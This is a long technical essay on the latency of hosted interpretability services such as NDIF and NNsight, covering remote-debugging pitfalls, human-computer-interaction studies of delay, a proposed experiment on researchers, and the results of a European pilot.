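Some jobs are too large for any of these round trips. *interpretability infra at frontier scale*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes an analysis of Kimi K2 Thinking, another very large open model, that needed the activations at one layer for 3 billion tokens, about 33 TB when compressed. At 100 tokens per second the run would have taken 347 days, so the company used inference servers that process tens of thousands of tokens per second. At 20,000 per second the run takes about 42 hours. Downloading the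 activations at 60 MB/s would take more than six days, so the analysis has to run where they are stored.

vLLM-Lens can return activations over the web as base64 text, according to its PyPI page, *vLLM plugin for interacting with activations during inference*. Base64 uses four characters for every three bytes, so without compression the 5.4 GB from the earlier example would become 7.2 GB and take two minutes to download instead of 89 seconds.

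### Encryption inside a secure enclave

None of these teams ran a GPU in confidential-computing mode, so their timings leave out the delay that a secure enclave adds. In this mode, the hardware keeps the machine's owner and other users from reading the data. On Nvidia's H100, the CPU and GPU encrypt the data they send each other, but the GPU computes on unencrypted data in its own protected memory. The mode should therefore slow these transfers much more than the computation.

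Interpretability researchers often copy activations out of GPU memory to save or plot them. For a rough estimate, we can assume that the link that carries these copies transfers 25 GB per second normally and 4 GB per second with encryption.

| What crosses the link | Size | Normal | Encrypted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score per layer and prompt | 10 KB | Under 1 ms | Under 1 ms |
| Outputs of all layers, all tokens | 5.4 GB | 0.2 s | 1.4 s |
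| Weights of Llama 3.1 70B | 141 GB | 6 s | 35 s |

On these assumptions, patching that returns only scores would run at nearly full speed. Extracting every activation would take about a second longer, which a researcher might notice in a notebook inside the enclave but would not notice next to an 89-second download. Loading the 70B model might not slow down much either, because the node in the NDIF test took 44 seconds to load it without encryption.

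The estimate covers only large copies. Setting up the encryption takes a fixed amount of time per transfer, so code that copies one number to the CPU after every layer could slow down more than expected from the amount of data. Researchers can avoid this by keeping the values on the GPU and copying them out together at the end. The slowdown is harder to predict for models spread over several GPUs, because the GPUs exchange data during each run, and whether that traffic is encrypted depends on the hardware.

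### A hundred simulated users

The tests described above timed requests without competing traffic. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also tested NDIF under load. They hosted Llama 3.1 8B on one 48 GB GPU and simulated between 1 and 100 simultaneous users, each as a separate process. Each simulated user sent a prompt of up to 24 repetitions of the word "hello" and requested the output of one randomly chosen layer. The median response time rose roughly linearly with the number of users, and response times also varied more. The team published these results as a chart without a table.

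If a server handles requests one at a time, response time should grow linearly with the number of users. When each run takes s seconds and each of N users sends a new request as soon as the last one returns, a user's request waits for everyone else's, so the response time is about N × s. With half-second runs, 100 such users would each wait about 50 seconds.

The simulation's request pattern was much harsher than real use, because researchers pause between runs to read the result and write the next experiment. If 100 people each spend a minute doing this, half-second runs keep the model busy about 80% of the time, and the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula gives a mean wait of about one second.

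In another respect the simulation was much gentler than real use, because its requests were all short and each returned at most about 0.2 MB. None ran a two-minute training session or downloaded gigabytes of activations. A log of real requests, with arrival times, run times and download sizes, would show how these two differences balance out, and the service's operators are best placed to publish one.

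All of these benchmarks timed scripts that already worked. Researchers working in a notebook often send code that fails, in which case the round trip returns only an error message and they have to send the experiment again.

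## Finding errors in code that runs on another machine

A researcher who makes a small mistake in a local notebook usually loses a few seconds. The code below runs Llama 3.1 8B directly through the Transformers library and tries to measure how similar the tokens' activations are to each other after the sixth layer:

```python
out = local_model(**inputs, output_hidden_states=True)
hidden = out.hidden_states[6]
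similarity = hidden @ hidden
```

The last line fails. For each prompt, `hidden` has one row per token and 4,096 columns, and `@` multiplies matrices, which works only if the first has as many columns as the second has rows. The second `hidden` should have been transposed, as `hidden.mT`. The error is easy to find because `out` and `hidden` are still in memory. The researcher types `hidden.shape`, sees the problem, and fixes and reruns the last line without running the model again.

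Here is the same mistake in a trace:

```python
with model.trace("The Louvre is located in the city of", remote=True):
    hidden = model.model.layers[5].output
    similarity = (hidden @ hidden).save()
```

When the code runs on a server, the researcher learns of the error only after the request has waited in the queue and the model has reached the sixth layer. Inspecting `hidden` takes another request, because it never reached the notebook. A debugger, which pauses a program at a chosen line, doesn't help either, because the program is running on someone else's machine.

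A failed trace loses its unsaved values whether it runs locally or remotely. The researcher can repeat a local trace in a third of a second, but each remote failure adds a round trip. If a fraction p of requests fail, each usable result takes 1/(1 − p) requests on average. With an overhead of 8 seconds per request and one request in three failing, the researcher waits an average of 12 seconds per usable result, plus the time for any requests sent only to inspect a value.

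### How requests fail

Access problems tend to show up early. NNsight has to download the empty copy of the model from Hugging Face before it can send anything (Fiotto-Kaufman et al.), so a researcher without the provider's permission finds out then. lmprobe, a third-party library for training probes, reports a missing access key before it contacts the server.

Forgetting to save a value costs a full round trip:

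```python
with model.trace(prompt, remote=True):
    hidden = model.model.layers[5].output
    size = hidden[0, -1].norm()

print(size)
```

The experiment runs correctly, but the server discards `size`, and the `print` line raises a `NameError` because the notebook has no such variable. The problem is worse if an earlier cell already defined `size`, because the notebook then prints the old number without an error and the researcher may mistake it for the new result.

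Unbounded loops can produce the same `NameError` even when the researcher saves everything. NNsight's `tracer.iter[:]` is an unbounded loop over the tokens a model generates. According to PyPI's page for version 0.6.2, code after such a loop never runs because the loop keeps waiting for another token. The page for version 0.8.4 recommends a fixed range such as `tracer.iter[:5]`.

Helper functions fail for a different reason:

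```python
from my_metrics import logit_gap

with model.trace(prompt, remote=True):
    gap = logit_gap(model.output.logits[0, -1]).save()
```

If a trace uses a function from a file on the researcher's laptop, such as `my_metrics.py`, the server won't have that file. The researcher learns this when the server tries to load or run the code. Fiotto-Kaufman's guide to NNsight's internals has a section on a whitelist of Python modules, so even a popular public package may be unavailable. The simplest fix is to copy the function's definition into the trace, which works if the function doesn't depend on other missing modules.

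Running out of memory often takes the longest to discover. This trace is the logit lens from earlier, without the `[:, -1]` that limited it to the last token:

```python
with model.trace(prompts, remote=True):
    guesses = list().save()
    for layer in model.model.layers:
        guesses.append(model.lm_head(model.model.norm(layer.output)))
```

For 32 prompts of 128 tokens, the scores take up 1.05 GB per layer. Over the 80 layers of Llama 3.1 70B, they take up 84 GB, more than an 80 GB GPU could hold even with no model on it. The run may get through dozens of layers before it fails, depending on how much GPU memory is free, so the same code could work one day and fail the next.

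A dropped connection can cause a valid request to fail. If the researcher's laptop goes to sleep while the job runs, the job may finish without the notebook being notified. The researcher then sees a connection error, or nothing if the notebook keeps waiting. The researcher can safely resend the same experiment, because NDIF's interventions don't permanently change the model, but has to wait again. Participants in the European pilot asked for automatic retries.

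Researchers can limit the damage by collecting results in the notebook as they arrive:

```python
scores = []
for i, prompt in enumerate(prompts):
    with model.trace(prompt, remote=True):
        score = model.output.logits[0, -1, answer].save()
    scores.append(score)
```

If the connection fails partway, `scores` still holds everything that has arrived and `i` shows where to resume, but each prompt requires its own round trip.

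Some mistakes raise no error anywhere. In the Louvre experiment, the researcher copies the activations at position -7, the end of the landmark's name. If they wrote -6 instead, they would copy the activations for "is". The model would probably still answer "Paris", and the researcher might conclude that the sixth layer doesn't matter. With little extra work, the researcher can guard against such mistakes by having the trace also save something whose correct value they know, such as the token at the patched position.

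### Code that works locally and fails remotely

davidbau, in *Batch Dimension Inconsistency Between Local and Remote Execution*, describes a failure of this kind on NNsight's public issue tracker. (The account belongs to David Bau, NDIF's director.) He ran the same lines on Llama 3.1 8B locally and through NDIF, with NNsight 0.5.13 and the two-token prompt "Hello world". Locally, `layers[0].output[0]` had the shape [1, 2, 4096], for one prompt, two tokens and 4,096 values. Remotely it was [2, 4096]. Code that expected three dimensions worked on his machine and failed on the server with an `IndexError`, so authors of libraries had to check the number of dimensions before using a result.

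Bau describes this as the server removing the batch dimension, which indexes the prompts. A mismatch between software versions would explain it just as well. According to PyPI's page for NNsight 0.6.2, a GPT-2 layer returns a tuple whose first element holds the activations, so `.output[0]` extracts them. According to the page for version 0.8.4, the layer returns the activations directly, so `.output[0]` would select the first prompt. If Bau's machine followed the older convention and the server the newer one, the shapes would differ as he reports.

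A request with two prompts would distinguish the explanations. Squeezing removes a dimension only if its size is one, so the result would still cover both prompts, whereas a mismatch would drop the second. The mismatch would also be more dangerous, because `.output[0][:] = 0` would zero the layer for only the first prompt, without raising an error.

In the Hugging Face post *nnsight error in demo*, marinapol reported that the last cell of a tutorial showed an error that had not been there a week before. The post doesn't mention remote execution, but it illustrates how a notebook can stop working even though its owner changed nothing. lmprobe's developer notes that remote runs return a different type of object from local ones, which the library has to check for.

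People open issues when something breaks and rarely post about requests that worked, so an issue tracker over-represents failures. These reports show that such failures happen, but calculating their rate would require the server's counts of failed and successful requests.

### Checking a trace before sending it

Researchers can catch some of these mistakes without sending anything to the remote machine. NNsight uses PyTorch's FakeTensors, which have a shape and a data type but no data. When code multiplies two of them, PyTorch works out the shape of the result and skips the arithmetic. If the shapes don't fit together, it raises an error just as it would with real values.

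This lets a laptop rehearse an experiment on a model far too large for it. In a design diagram from NDIF, the library simulates the huge model's steps without data, interleaved with the researcher's own steps, before the request goes to the server. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe this check as happening while the library builds the graph of operations. The current version offers it as a separate command:

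```python
import nnsight

with model.scan("The Louvre is located in the city of"):
    hidden = model.model.layers[5].output
    similarity = nnsight.save(hidden @ hidden)
```

The scan fails at the multiplication without a round trip. Values must be saved in a scan too, so a researcher who changes `trace` to `scan` and runs the rest of the cell can find a forgotten `.save()`. A scan should also catch code that reads layers in the wrong order, since it goes through the model in the usual order.

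A scan can't check anything that depends on actual numbers. Suppose a trace contains this line:

```python
if hidden[0, -1].norm() > 100:
    hidden[0, -1] = 0
```

A FakeTensor has no norm to compare with 100, so the scan can't determine which branch will run. A researcher who writes such conditions into a trace loses part of the check.

Running the same code on a small model tests it on real values. Doing this through NDIF also tests the server's software, but adds a short round trip.

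| Mistake | Scan | Small model, run locally | Small model, run through NDIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes that don't fit together | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Value not saved | Yes, if the lines after the block run too | Yes | Yes |
| Helper missing on the server | No | No | Yes |
| Server returns a different shape | No | No | Yes, if both models have the same architecture |
| Out of memory | No | Rarely | Rarely |
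| Dropped connection | No | No | No |

Testing on a small model hides memory problems because the model and its inputs are both smaller. With two prompts of ten tokens, the faulty logit lens needs only 164 MB on the 8B model. A scan at least reports the true shapes for the large model. Small models also cause false alarms. A correct experiment on layer 60 of the 70B model fails on the 8B model, which has only 32 layers.

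In January 2026, Fiotto-Kaufman added a `compare()` function to NNsight that lists the packages whose versions differ between the researcher's machine and the server, highlighting important ones such as `nnsight`, `transformers` and `torch`. The list should include the kind of mismatch that may have caused the problem Bau reported. Most version differences are harmless, so a listed difference is only a possible cause of an error.

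### What comes back from a failed run

When a remote run fails, the researcher needs to know which line caused the error. Python normally shows a traceback, which lists the lines that were running when the error occurred. A traceback from a server can be hard to read because much of it concerns the server's own code. The January 2026 release reworked these messages to wrap remote exceptions in a formatted traceback.

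Even a perfect traceback gives only the location of the error. For the failed multiplication, it would point to `hidden @ hidden`, and the researcher would still have to guess or request the shape of `hidden`. Print statements, which Fiotto-Kaufman's guide covers for remote traces, can supply some of the missing information. If the server forwards printed text while the job is running, a researcher who adds `print(hidden.shape)` above a risky line should get the shape back even if that line fails.

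The guide also covers `tracer.local()`, which runs code on the researcher's machine in the middle of a remote job. This avoids the missing-helper problem, because `my_metrics` is available there, and lets the researcher examine a value during the run. It works much better for a few scores than for a whole layer's activations, which would first have to travel to the notebook.

### Late errors in sessions

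An error near the end of a session can waste the whole request. In the 2024 design, the server gathers saved values only after the run, so the results of earlier traces would presumably be lost too.

Suppose a researcher has n traces, each with run time S, and an overhead of h per request. The last trace contains f errors, and the researcher finds them one at a time. Sent separately, the traces take (n + f)(h + S), because only the last one has to be repeated. A session takes (f + 1)(h + nS), because everything is repeated. The difference between the two simplifies to (n − 1)(h − fS), so the session is still quicker whenever

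fS < h.

In the earlier example, with 200 training steps of half a second each and an overhead of 2 seconds, a session with one late error takes 204 seconds and separate requests take 502.5. The two take equal time if the researcher makes four late errors. With ten one-minute traces, an error-free session takes 602 seconds and separate requests take 620, a difference of 18 seconds. A single late error raises these times to 1,204 and 682 seconds, which makes the session almost nine minutes slower.

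A trial session with one or two steps catches most coding errors and takes only a short request. It misses errors that build up, such as a list that gradually fills the GPU's memory. Splitting the training into shorter sessions limits the time lost to these errors. Four sessions of 50 steps take 108 seconds, compared with 102 for a single session of 200, and a late error wastes at most 27 seconds.

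### The dispute over TensorFlow and PyTorch

Programmers argued about deferred execution long before anyone offered remote interpretability. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues trace the idea behind NNsight's graph to earlier deep-learning libraries, among them Theano and Google's TensorFlow. In TensorFlow's original version, released in 2015, a program first described a computation and then ran it:

```python
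x = tf.placeholder(tf.float32, [None, 4096])
y = tf.matmul(x, x)
print(y)                        # a description, without numbers

with tf.Session() as session:
    session.run(y, {x: data})   # the error appears here
```

This is the mistake from the start of the section. `None` means the number of rows is not yet known, so TensorFlow can't reject the multiplication until the data arrives. The error may then appear far from the faulty line.

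PyTorch, which Facebook's researchers released in 2017, ran each operation immediately. Programmers could print any value, use ordinary `if` statements and step through the code with a debugger. Defenders of graphs replied that a library that has the whole computation in advance can make it faster, spread it over many machines and run it without Python. TensorFlow introduced an immediate mode in 2017 and made it the default in version 2.0, in 2019, while keeping graphs as an option. PyTorch 2.0, released in 2023, added a compiler that extracts graphs from ordinary code to make it run faster.

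The outcome is good evidence that programmers preferred immediate execution. It is weaker evidence of how much time they lost to deferred execution, because they also chose between the libraries for other reasons, such as which one their colleagues used and how often each library's commands changed.

The TensorFlow team could also make the switch without adding much delay, because the program and its data were usually on the same machine. Over a network, immediate execution is slow, as the patching test with Petals showed. To let researchers inspect values after a trace ends, a hosted service would have to keep each person's variables in memory between requests. If 16 researchers each left 5.4 GB of activations on the server while they thought about the next step, the activations would take up 86 GB, more than an H100 can hold.

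## Experiments on how delay changes exploration

The dispute over TensorFlow gives only indirect evidence of how waiting hinders people. Researchers in human-computer interaction have measured this more directly by adding a delay to software, keeping everything else the same, and counting what people do and find out. Most of these experiments used charts or pictures, where people act every few seconds. A researcher writing a patching experiment may act only every few minutes, so it isn't obvious how far the results apply.

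### Recommended response times

*The Role of Latency and Task Complexity in Predicting Visual Search Behavior* (Battle, Crouser and colleagues, 2019) traces advice on response times to Miller, who suggested limits for 17 kinds of task in 1968. Later writers reduced such advice to a few thresholds. People perceive a response within 0.1 seconds as instantaneous. About one second is the limit for an uninterrupted flow of thought, according to *Progressive Analytics* (2016). *How Progressive Visualizations Affect Exploratory Analysis* (Zgraggen, Galakatos and colleagues, 2017) cites ten seconds as the average attention span.

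A textbook by Shneiderman and Plaisant allows response times of one second for simple, frequent tasks, 2 to 4 seconds for common tasks, and 8 to 12 seconds for complex ones. Battle and colleagues point out that the textbook doesn't define these categories. If patching counts as complex, the remote runs of Llama models in the 2024 benchmarks, which took one to two and a half seconds, were well under the 8-to-12-second limit. The mean queue wait of 88 seconds calculated earlier for a busy service would far exceed it.

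Most of the evidence behind the 0.1-second rule comes from simple actions such as mouse clicks and keystrokes. Battle and colleagues also cite studies of matrix problems and computer-aided design, in which people tolerated much longer response times. Delay did not affect their performance on the matrix problems.

### Half a second in interactive charts

In *The Effects of Interactive Latency on Exploratory Visual Analysis*, Liu and Heer (2014) studied a delay close to the one a hosted service adds. They recruited 16 people from the San Francisco Bay Area who had analysed data with tools such as Excel, R and Tableau. Each person spent up to 30 minutes exploring each of two datasets, one with 4.5 million check-ins from a location-sharing service and the other with 140 million records of US flights.

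The software showed each dataset in several linked charts. Moving the mouse over a bar in one chart, or brushing it, highlighted the matching records in the others. In one of the two sessions, the software added 500 milliseconds to every brush, selection, pan and zoom. Half the participants had the slow session first, and none knew about the delay in advance. Liu and Heer had tried adding one second in a pilot, but participants found the system unusable.

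| Operation | Normal response | With the delay | Effect on how often people tried it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brush | 20 ms | 520 ms | Less often |
| Select | 20 ms | 520 ms | No significant change |
| Pan | 100 ms | 600 ms | No significant change |
| Zoom | 1,000 ms | 1,500 ms | Borderline (p < 0.1) |

Brushing was the operation most sensitive to delay. At 20 milliseconds the charts seemed to move with the mouse, and one participant compared the effect to a movie. A half-second delay removed this impression. It also made participants less likely to brush several times in a row, and they tended to adjust the colour scale instead, which had no added delay. Zooming already took a second, so the delay made it only 50% longer.

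The software also loaded fewer distinct pieces of data in the slow sessions, so participants covered less of each dataset. Part of this reduction came from the software itself, because the delayed version dropped a brush if a newer one arrived before it could respond.

To measure what people learned, Liu and Heer asked them to think aloud and sorted their statements into categories. An observation described a single state of the charts, a generalisation drew on several states, and a hypothesis was a conjecture about the data. Participants produced all three at a lower rate with the delay. They didn't ask questions at a significantly lower rate or stop any earlier, so they probably hadn't just lost interest. The rate fell for statements that combined several charts, which depend on brushing, but didn't change significantly for statements about a single chart. Liu did most of the coding and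 revised it with Heer, which leaves some room for bias.

Six of the 16 participants noticed no difference in responsiveness between the sessions, and 15 didn't think the delay had influenced them. People may therefore fail to report the effect of a short delay.

The delay also seemed to have an after-effect. Participants who started with the slow version made observations and generalisations at a lower rate in their second session, even though the software was then fast. Liu and Heer report a similar effect in web search, where people who experienced an extra 300 milliseconds of delay searched less during the delay and for days after it was removed.

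The evidence for the after-effect in the chart experiment is fairly weak. Each person had one slow and one fast session, so the test effectively compares the eight people who had the slow session first with the eight who had the fast session first. The result would look much the same if the slow-first group happened to contain quieter people. The effect appeared in two of the eleven spoken measures and not in the software's logs of operations. If the effect is real, a researcher who learned to patch on a slow service might remain cautious after moving to a fast machine.

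### Waits of six and twelve seconds

Zgraggen and colleagues tested delays closer to those of a moderately busy hosted service. Their 24 participants were students at a US university, 21 of them halfway through an introductory data science course. Each student explored three small datasets, about cars, wines and the US census, for up to 12 minutes per dataset.

For one dataset, the charts appeared within about 0.13 seconds. For another, the software used what Zgraggen and colleagues call a blocking display, which showed nothing until a fixed delay had passed, 6 seconds for half the students and 12 for the rest. For the remaining dataset, it used a progressive display, which immediately showed a rough answer from a tenth of the data and refined it until the same delay had passed.

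An insight was any piece of knowledge a student stated, such as "France produces more wines than the US." The effect size r in the last column compares the instant and blocking displays and ranges from 0 (no effect) to 1.

| Measure, per minute | Instant | Progressive | Blocking | Blocking compared with instant | Effect size r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insights | 1.48 | 1.36 | 1.07 | 28% lower | 0.38 |
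| Share of possible charts created | 1.55% | 1.31% | 0.85% | 46% lower | 0.74 |
| Brushes | 4.64 | 2.11 | 1.19 | 74% lower | 0.41 |

All the differences between instant and blocking displays were significant. The progressive display was significantly worse than the instant one only for brushing.

These results don't show whether delay slows people only by making them wait or also by disrupting their thinking. The students took about 41 seconds per insight with the instant display and 56 seconds with the blocking one. The average delay was 9 seconds, so fewer than two waits per insight would account for the extra 15 seconds. But students could work in another chart while one was loading, and they often moved on before a result was complete.

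The students also adapted to the delay by brushing less, about once per insight with blocking charts compared with about three times with instant charts. One student said that the wait gave them time to think but might stop them from finding interesting facts, because they went in with an idea of what might be true instead of trying things at random. The originality of the insights, measured by how few other students had the same one, didn't change significantly.

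No measure differed significantly between the 6-second and 12-second delays. With only 12 students in each group, this rules out a very large difference but not a moderate one.

### When one side of the screen is slower

Battle and colleagues found much weaker effects than those in the two chart experiments, even with delays of up to 14 seconds. They recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and asked them to find a picture of a dinosaur in a grid of 400 pictures, most of them birds. Participants could see about 1% of the grid at a time and dragged it to see more.

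The grid secretly contained two dinosaurs. Pictures on the way to one appeared immediately, and pictures on the way to the other took up to 14 seconds. Without a delay, about half of the people should find the first dinosaur before the second. If delay affects where people search, more of them should.

In the three versions of the task, participants had no hint, knew that the dinosaur was in the left half, or knew two exact places where it could be. About 20 people completed each combination of hint and delay, and the table shows how many found the fast dinosaur first.

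| Longest delay | No hint | Left half | Two exact places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 58% | 50% | 48% |
| 2.5 s | 57% | 73% | 60% |
| 7 s | 70% | 68% | 83% |
| 10 s | 65% | 70% | 82% |
| 14 s | 76% | 60% | 95% |

Delay had a significant effect only when participants knew the two places. Battle and colleagues conclude that delay influences people more when the task is easier. They suggest that task difficulty, people's expectations and how researchers model delay could explain the disagreement with earlier work. Liu and Heer compared two fixed delays, which can make a gradual effect look like a threshold. When Battle and colleagues repeated the two-places task with a random maximum delay for each person, the share who found the fast dinosaur first rose gradually from about 50% to 85%, but this trend was only borderline significant.

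Battle and colleagues also had participants search for a known target, while people exploring charts don't know what they will find. The researchers measured which direction people searched in, not how quickly they finished. Someone who waits 14 seconds for each picture is slower whichever way they go, so a lack of effect on direction doesn't mean the delay was harmless.

In a 2017 doctoral thesis, *Behavior-Driven Optimization Techniques for Scalable Data Exploration*, Battle had already tested eight versions of the picture search with 858 participants, of whom 692 finished. The 2019 paper seems to reuse three of these versions, since the participant numbers match, so the two aren't independent evidence.

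Delay had a significant effect in three of the eight versions. In those three, participants either knew where both dinosaurs were, knew two places where a single one might be, or searched a grid with dozens of easy-to-spot targets. With dozens of targets, the share who searched mainly the fast half rose from 2 of 22 without a delay to 20 of 25 with a 14-second delay. Delay had no significant effect on people without any hint, and warning them that some actions might be slow made no difference. Time pressure had only a borderline effect.

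Battle infers that delay affects experts most, because they know enough to avoid the slow regions. The statistics don't support this very well. In a direct test, the effect of delay did not differ significantly between versions (p = 0.53). Delay could have had a similar effect in every version, and groups of about 20 people could have been too small to show it each time.

The idea is still plausible for interpretability. If one promising experiment uses a small model that responds at once and another uses a large model behind a queue, a researcher would probably run the quick one first. Over a year, this might affect which models people study as well as how many experiments they complete.

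### Planning more and trying less

People can partly make up for a delay by thinking harder before they act. Liu and Heer describe experiments by O'Hara and Payne with the 8-puzzle, in which players slide numbered tiles into order. When each move required typing a command instead of pressing a key, players planned more and solved the puzzle in fewer moves. When the software locked them out for four seconds after each move, they again made fewer moves and worked out more in their heads.

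Planning works well in the 8-puzzle because players know the rules and can predict the result of every move. An interpretability researcher often can't predict what patching the twentieth layer will do, which is why they need the experiment. Planning helps them more in deciding what to include in a request.

### Waits of a minute or more

None of these experiments made people wait longer than 14 seconds, while a queue or a large download can take minutes. Experiments that impose such long waits on people writing code in notebooks are hard to find. *Charting EDA* (2024) recorded 13 data science professionals thinking aloud as they analysed data in notebooks, but it did not add a delay.

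People will probably start doing something else during a wait of a minute or more. One student in the blocking condition of Zgraggen and colleagues' experiment did so with delays of only 6 or 12 seconds: "I used the loading time to do something else." The time lost can then be shorter or longer than the wait itself. A researcher who plans the next experiment while waiting loses little, but one who opens their email may come back well after the result has arrived and then need time to remember why they wanted it.

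The extra time per iteration is then roughly

E = h − u + p × r

where h is the overhead of the request, u the part of the wait spent on work the researcher would have had to do anyway, p the probability that they switch to something else, and r the time they lose by returning late and picking up the thread. The table assumes that each iteration takes five minutes without a delay, which allows 12 per hour.

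| What happens during the wait | h | u | p | r | Extra time | Iterations per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because it is too short | 2 s | 0 s | 0 | – | 2 s | 11.9 |
| Mostly planning the next experiment | 120 s | 100 s | 0 | – | 20 s | 11.3 |
| Watching the screen | 120 s | 0 s | 0 | – | 120 s | 8.6 |
| Switching tasks half the time | 120 s | 0 s | 0.5 | 300 s | 270 s | 6.3 |

The same two-minute wait could reduce a researcher's iterations by 6% or by nearly half. The earlier break-even calculation counted only h, so its result could be too high or too low when waits are long.

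Researchers can also use a wait by sending several independent experiments at once, which NNsight allows. In *Making Sense of Asynchrony in Interactive Data Visualizations*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2018) tested whether people send new requests before earlier ones finish when an interface lets them. When each new chart replaced the previous one, participants waited for a result before asking for the next, even though they didn't have to. When recent results stayed visible, they sent overlapping requests and finished their tasks faster.

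A notebook keeps the output under each cell, which should help if the researcher uses a new cell for each experiment. Someone who edits and reruns the same cell loses the previous output and is closer to the situation in which people waited.

### Does this apply to patching experiments?

The half second that Liu and Heer added falls within the 0.3 to 0.9 seconds that NDIF added to patching runs, but their result does not establish that the hosted service slows interpretability researchers' formation of hypotheses in the same way. The delay impaired brushing most, which people do many times a minute and which depends on seeing the charts move with the mouse. Researchers don't expect that kind of immediate response from a block of code that took three minutes to write. A short delay also hardly matters when each iteration takes five minutes, as the earlier calculation showed.

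Similarly, Liu and Heer cite a study of the strategy game Warcraft III in which delays of up to several seconds didn't significantly affect how well people played. Their explanation is that a player's success depends mainly on understanding the situation and choosing a strategy, which takes much longer than the delay.

By contrast, a researcher following up a surprising result may rerun a cell every ten seconds with a different layer number. A two-second delay then adds 20% to the time between runs and interrupts the researcher's comparison of each result with the last. NDIF's browser tool, Workbench, is even more like the linked charts, so a user who clicks through a model's layers may react much as the participants in these experiments did.

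Participants in the chart experiments gave up low-effort, unplanned actions first, and some discoveries come from those actions. A researcher who has to wait might still test the main hypothesis just as quickly but skip a check that seemed unlikely to matter. A count of completed iterations would not show this loss.

For short delays, the first argument seems stronger when researchers write code, and the second seems stronger when they click through results or rerun a cell with small changes. Waits of minutes leave a gap even in slow, careful work, and how much this harms the research depends on what the researcher does in the meantime. The experiments on charts and pictures provide little evidence about that effect.

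The success of the progressive display suggests a partial remedy. A trace could run on four prompts first and send those scores to the notebook with `tracer.local()` while it processes the other 28. This would help when the model is slow, and the researcher may be able to see from the rough scores that the experiment has failed. It wouldn't help with the queue wait, because the request produces nothing until it starts.

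### An experiment on interpretability researchers

No known experiment has imposed a delay on interpretability researchers. A fairly small one could test most of the arguments above.

Suppose 24 people with experience of activation patching each complete four 90-minute sessions on separate days, 144 hours in total. They all use Llama 3.1 8B on a reserved machine, and a modified copy of NNsight holds back every result, including error messages, for a set time:

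- no delay
- 2 seconds on every request
- 15 seconds on every request
- 120 seconds on one request in eight, chosen at random

The last two have the same mean, so comparing them shows whether occasional long waits, which are typical of a queue, do more harm than predictable short ones. *How Participants Respond to Computer Delays* (2024) tested the related hypothesis that more variable delays make people respond more slowly. Session order should vary between participants so that practice and after-effects don't favour one delay.

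The sessions need to be long. *Charting EDA* limited each analysis to 25 minutes, which is enough without a delay. With a two-minute wait on every request, a participant could complete only 12 in that time, even without stopping to think.

Each session also needs a problem with a known answer. The experimenters could take four copies of the model and train each to give a wrong answer when a certain kind of phrase appears, changing only two of its layers. Participants would try to identify the kind of phrase and the two layers. The experimenters could measure how long participants take to answer correctly, how many distinct hypotheses they state aloud, and how much time passes between a result arriving and their next request. The people who count the hypotheses shouldn't know which delay a participant had, so someone else would first remove remarks about waiting from the transcripts.

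To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two delays at the 5% significance level, a study like this needs about 7.8/d² participants, where d is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of participants' differences. With 24 people, d must be at least about 0.57. Detecting an effect half as large would take nearly 100 people. If the two-second delay showed no significant effect, it could still have a small one.

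A laboratory study would also miss some of the harm done by long waits, because people thinking aloud in front of an experimenter are unlikely to open their email. To measure task switching, volunteers could use the modified library for their ordinary work for several weeks, with a delay chosen at random each day. Few researchers would accept two-minute delays on their own projects, but more might accept 15 seconds.

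The operators of a hosted service could study the effects of delay without adding any, because queue waits already vary for reasons that have little to do with the waiting researcher. If a user takes longer to send the next request after a 60-second wait than after a 2-second one, the wait has probably interrupted their work. The analysis would have to compare requests from the same user at similar times of day, and exclude scripts that send dozens of requests at once and so create their own queue.

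## What users of hosted services report

Regular users of a hosted service should have some idea whether it slows them down, although most people in Liu and Heer's experiment were unaware of how the delay affected them. In 2025, Heithoff and colleagues gave 16 researchers six weeks on a small European counterpart of NDIF and asked how much time it had saved them. The answers ranged from 10% to more than 50%, but they are weak evidence about the pace of experiments, because probably only six people answered and the published results omit what those people compared the service with. Other reports from users mostly concern which experiments they could run at all.

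### The European pilot

Heithoff and colleagues built the service, called eDIF (European Deep Inference Fabric), at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany as part of a master's programme. The NDIF team advised them. The pilot ran from 12 May to 25 June 2025, and access was free.

The team recruited by email and on Discord. From 29 applicants, it chose 16 researchers from seven European countries. It looked for interpretability specialists who needed a lot of computing power, and checked whether their planned experiments would run on the available hardware.

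The server had eight RTX A6000 GPUs with 48 GB of memory each. Three models stayed loaded for most of the pilot:

| Model | Parameters | GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 8 billion | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 70.6 billion | 5 |

Together the models took up all eight GPUs. Two models couldn't share a GPU, even if one left most of the GPU's memory empty, so the team had to remove a model before it could add another. The server ran requests in the order they arrived.

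Participants started with tutorial notebooks, including one on gender bias in a model's output, and then worked on their own projects. They used activation patching and the logit lens the most. Some trained probes or worked with sparse autoencoders.

The server received few requests in mid-May and more than 700 on one day in late June. Heithoff and colleagues attribute the increase to growing familiarity with the service. The peak came in the last week of the project, so some participants may also have been hurrying to finish.

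A count of requests is also a poor measure of how many ideas people tried. If all 16 participants were active on the busiest day, they averaged about 44 requests each. One person could send 100 in a few minutes with a loop that submits each prompt separately, all within a single iteration. Retries after errors raise the count further.

### How many people answered

Participants rated onboarding and ease of use at 4.2 out of 5 on average, and the framework's intuitiveness at 4.0. About half estimated that the service saved them 10–30% of their time, 33% estimated 30–50%, and one person estimated more than 50%. All participants wanted to keep using it.

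Heithoff and colleagues write that "feedback participation was relatively low" and don't give the number of respondents, but their percentages allow a guess. They report that 83.3% of participants had partly integrated the service into their research. Among groups of up to 16 people, only groups of 6 or 12 can produce that percentage.

| Published figure | If 6 people answered | If 12 people answered |
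|---|---|---|
| About half saved 10–30% | 3 | 6 or 7 |
| 33% saved 30–50% | 2 | 4 |
| One person saved over 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 83.3% partly integrated the service | 5 | 10 |

Six is the more likely number, because three, two and one add up to six, and a team that heard from 12 of its 16 users would be unlikely to call participation low. This is an inference from rounded figures, and it assumes that the same people answered every question.

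If only six people responded, each answer moves a percentage by 17 points. Those six saved between 23% and 48% of their time on average, depending on where in each range they fell. If the other ten participants saved nothing, the average for the whole group drops to between 9% and 18%. It would be lower still if the service slowed some of them down.

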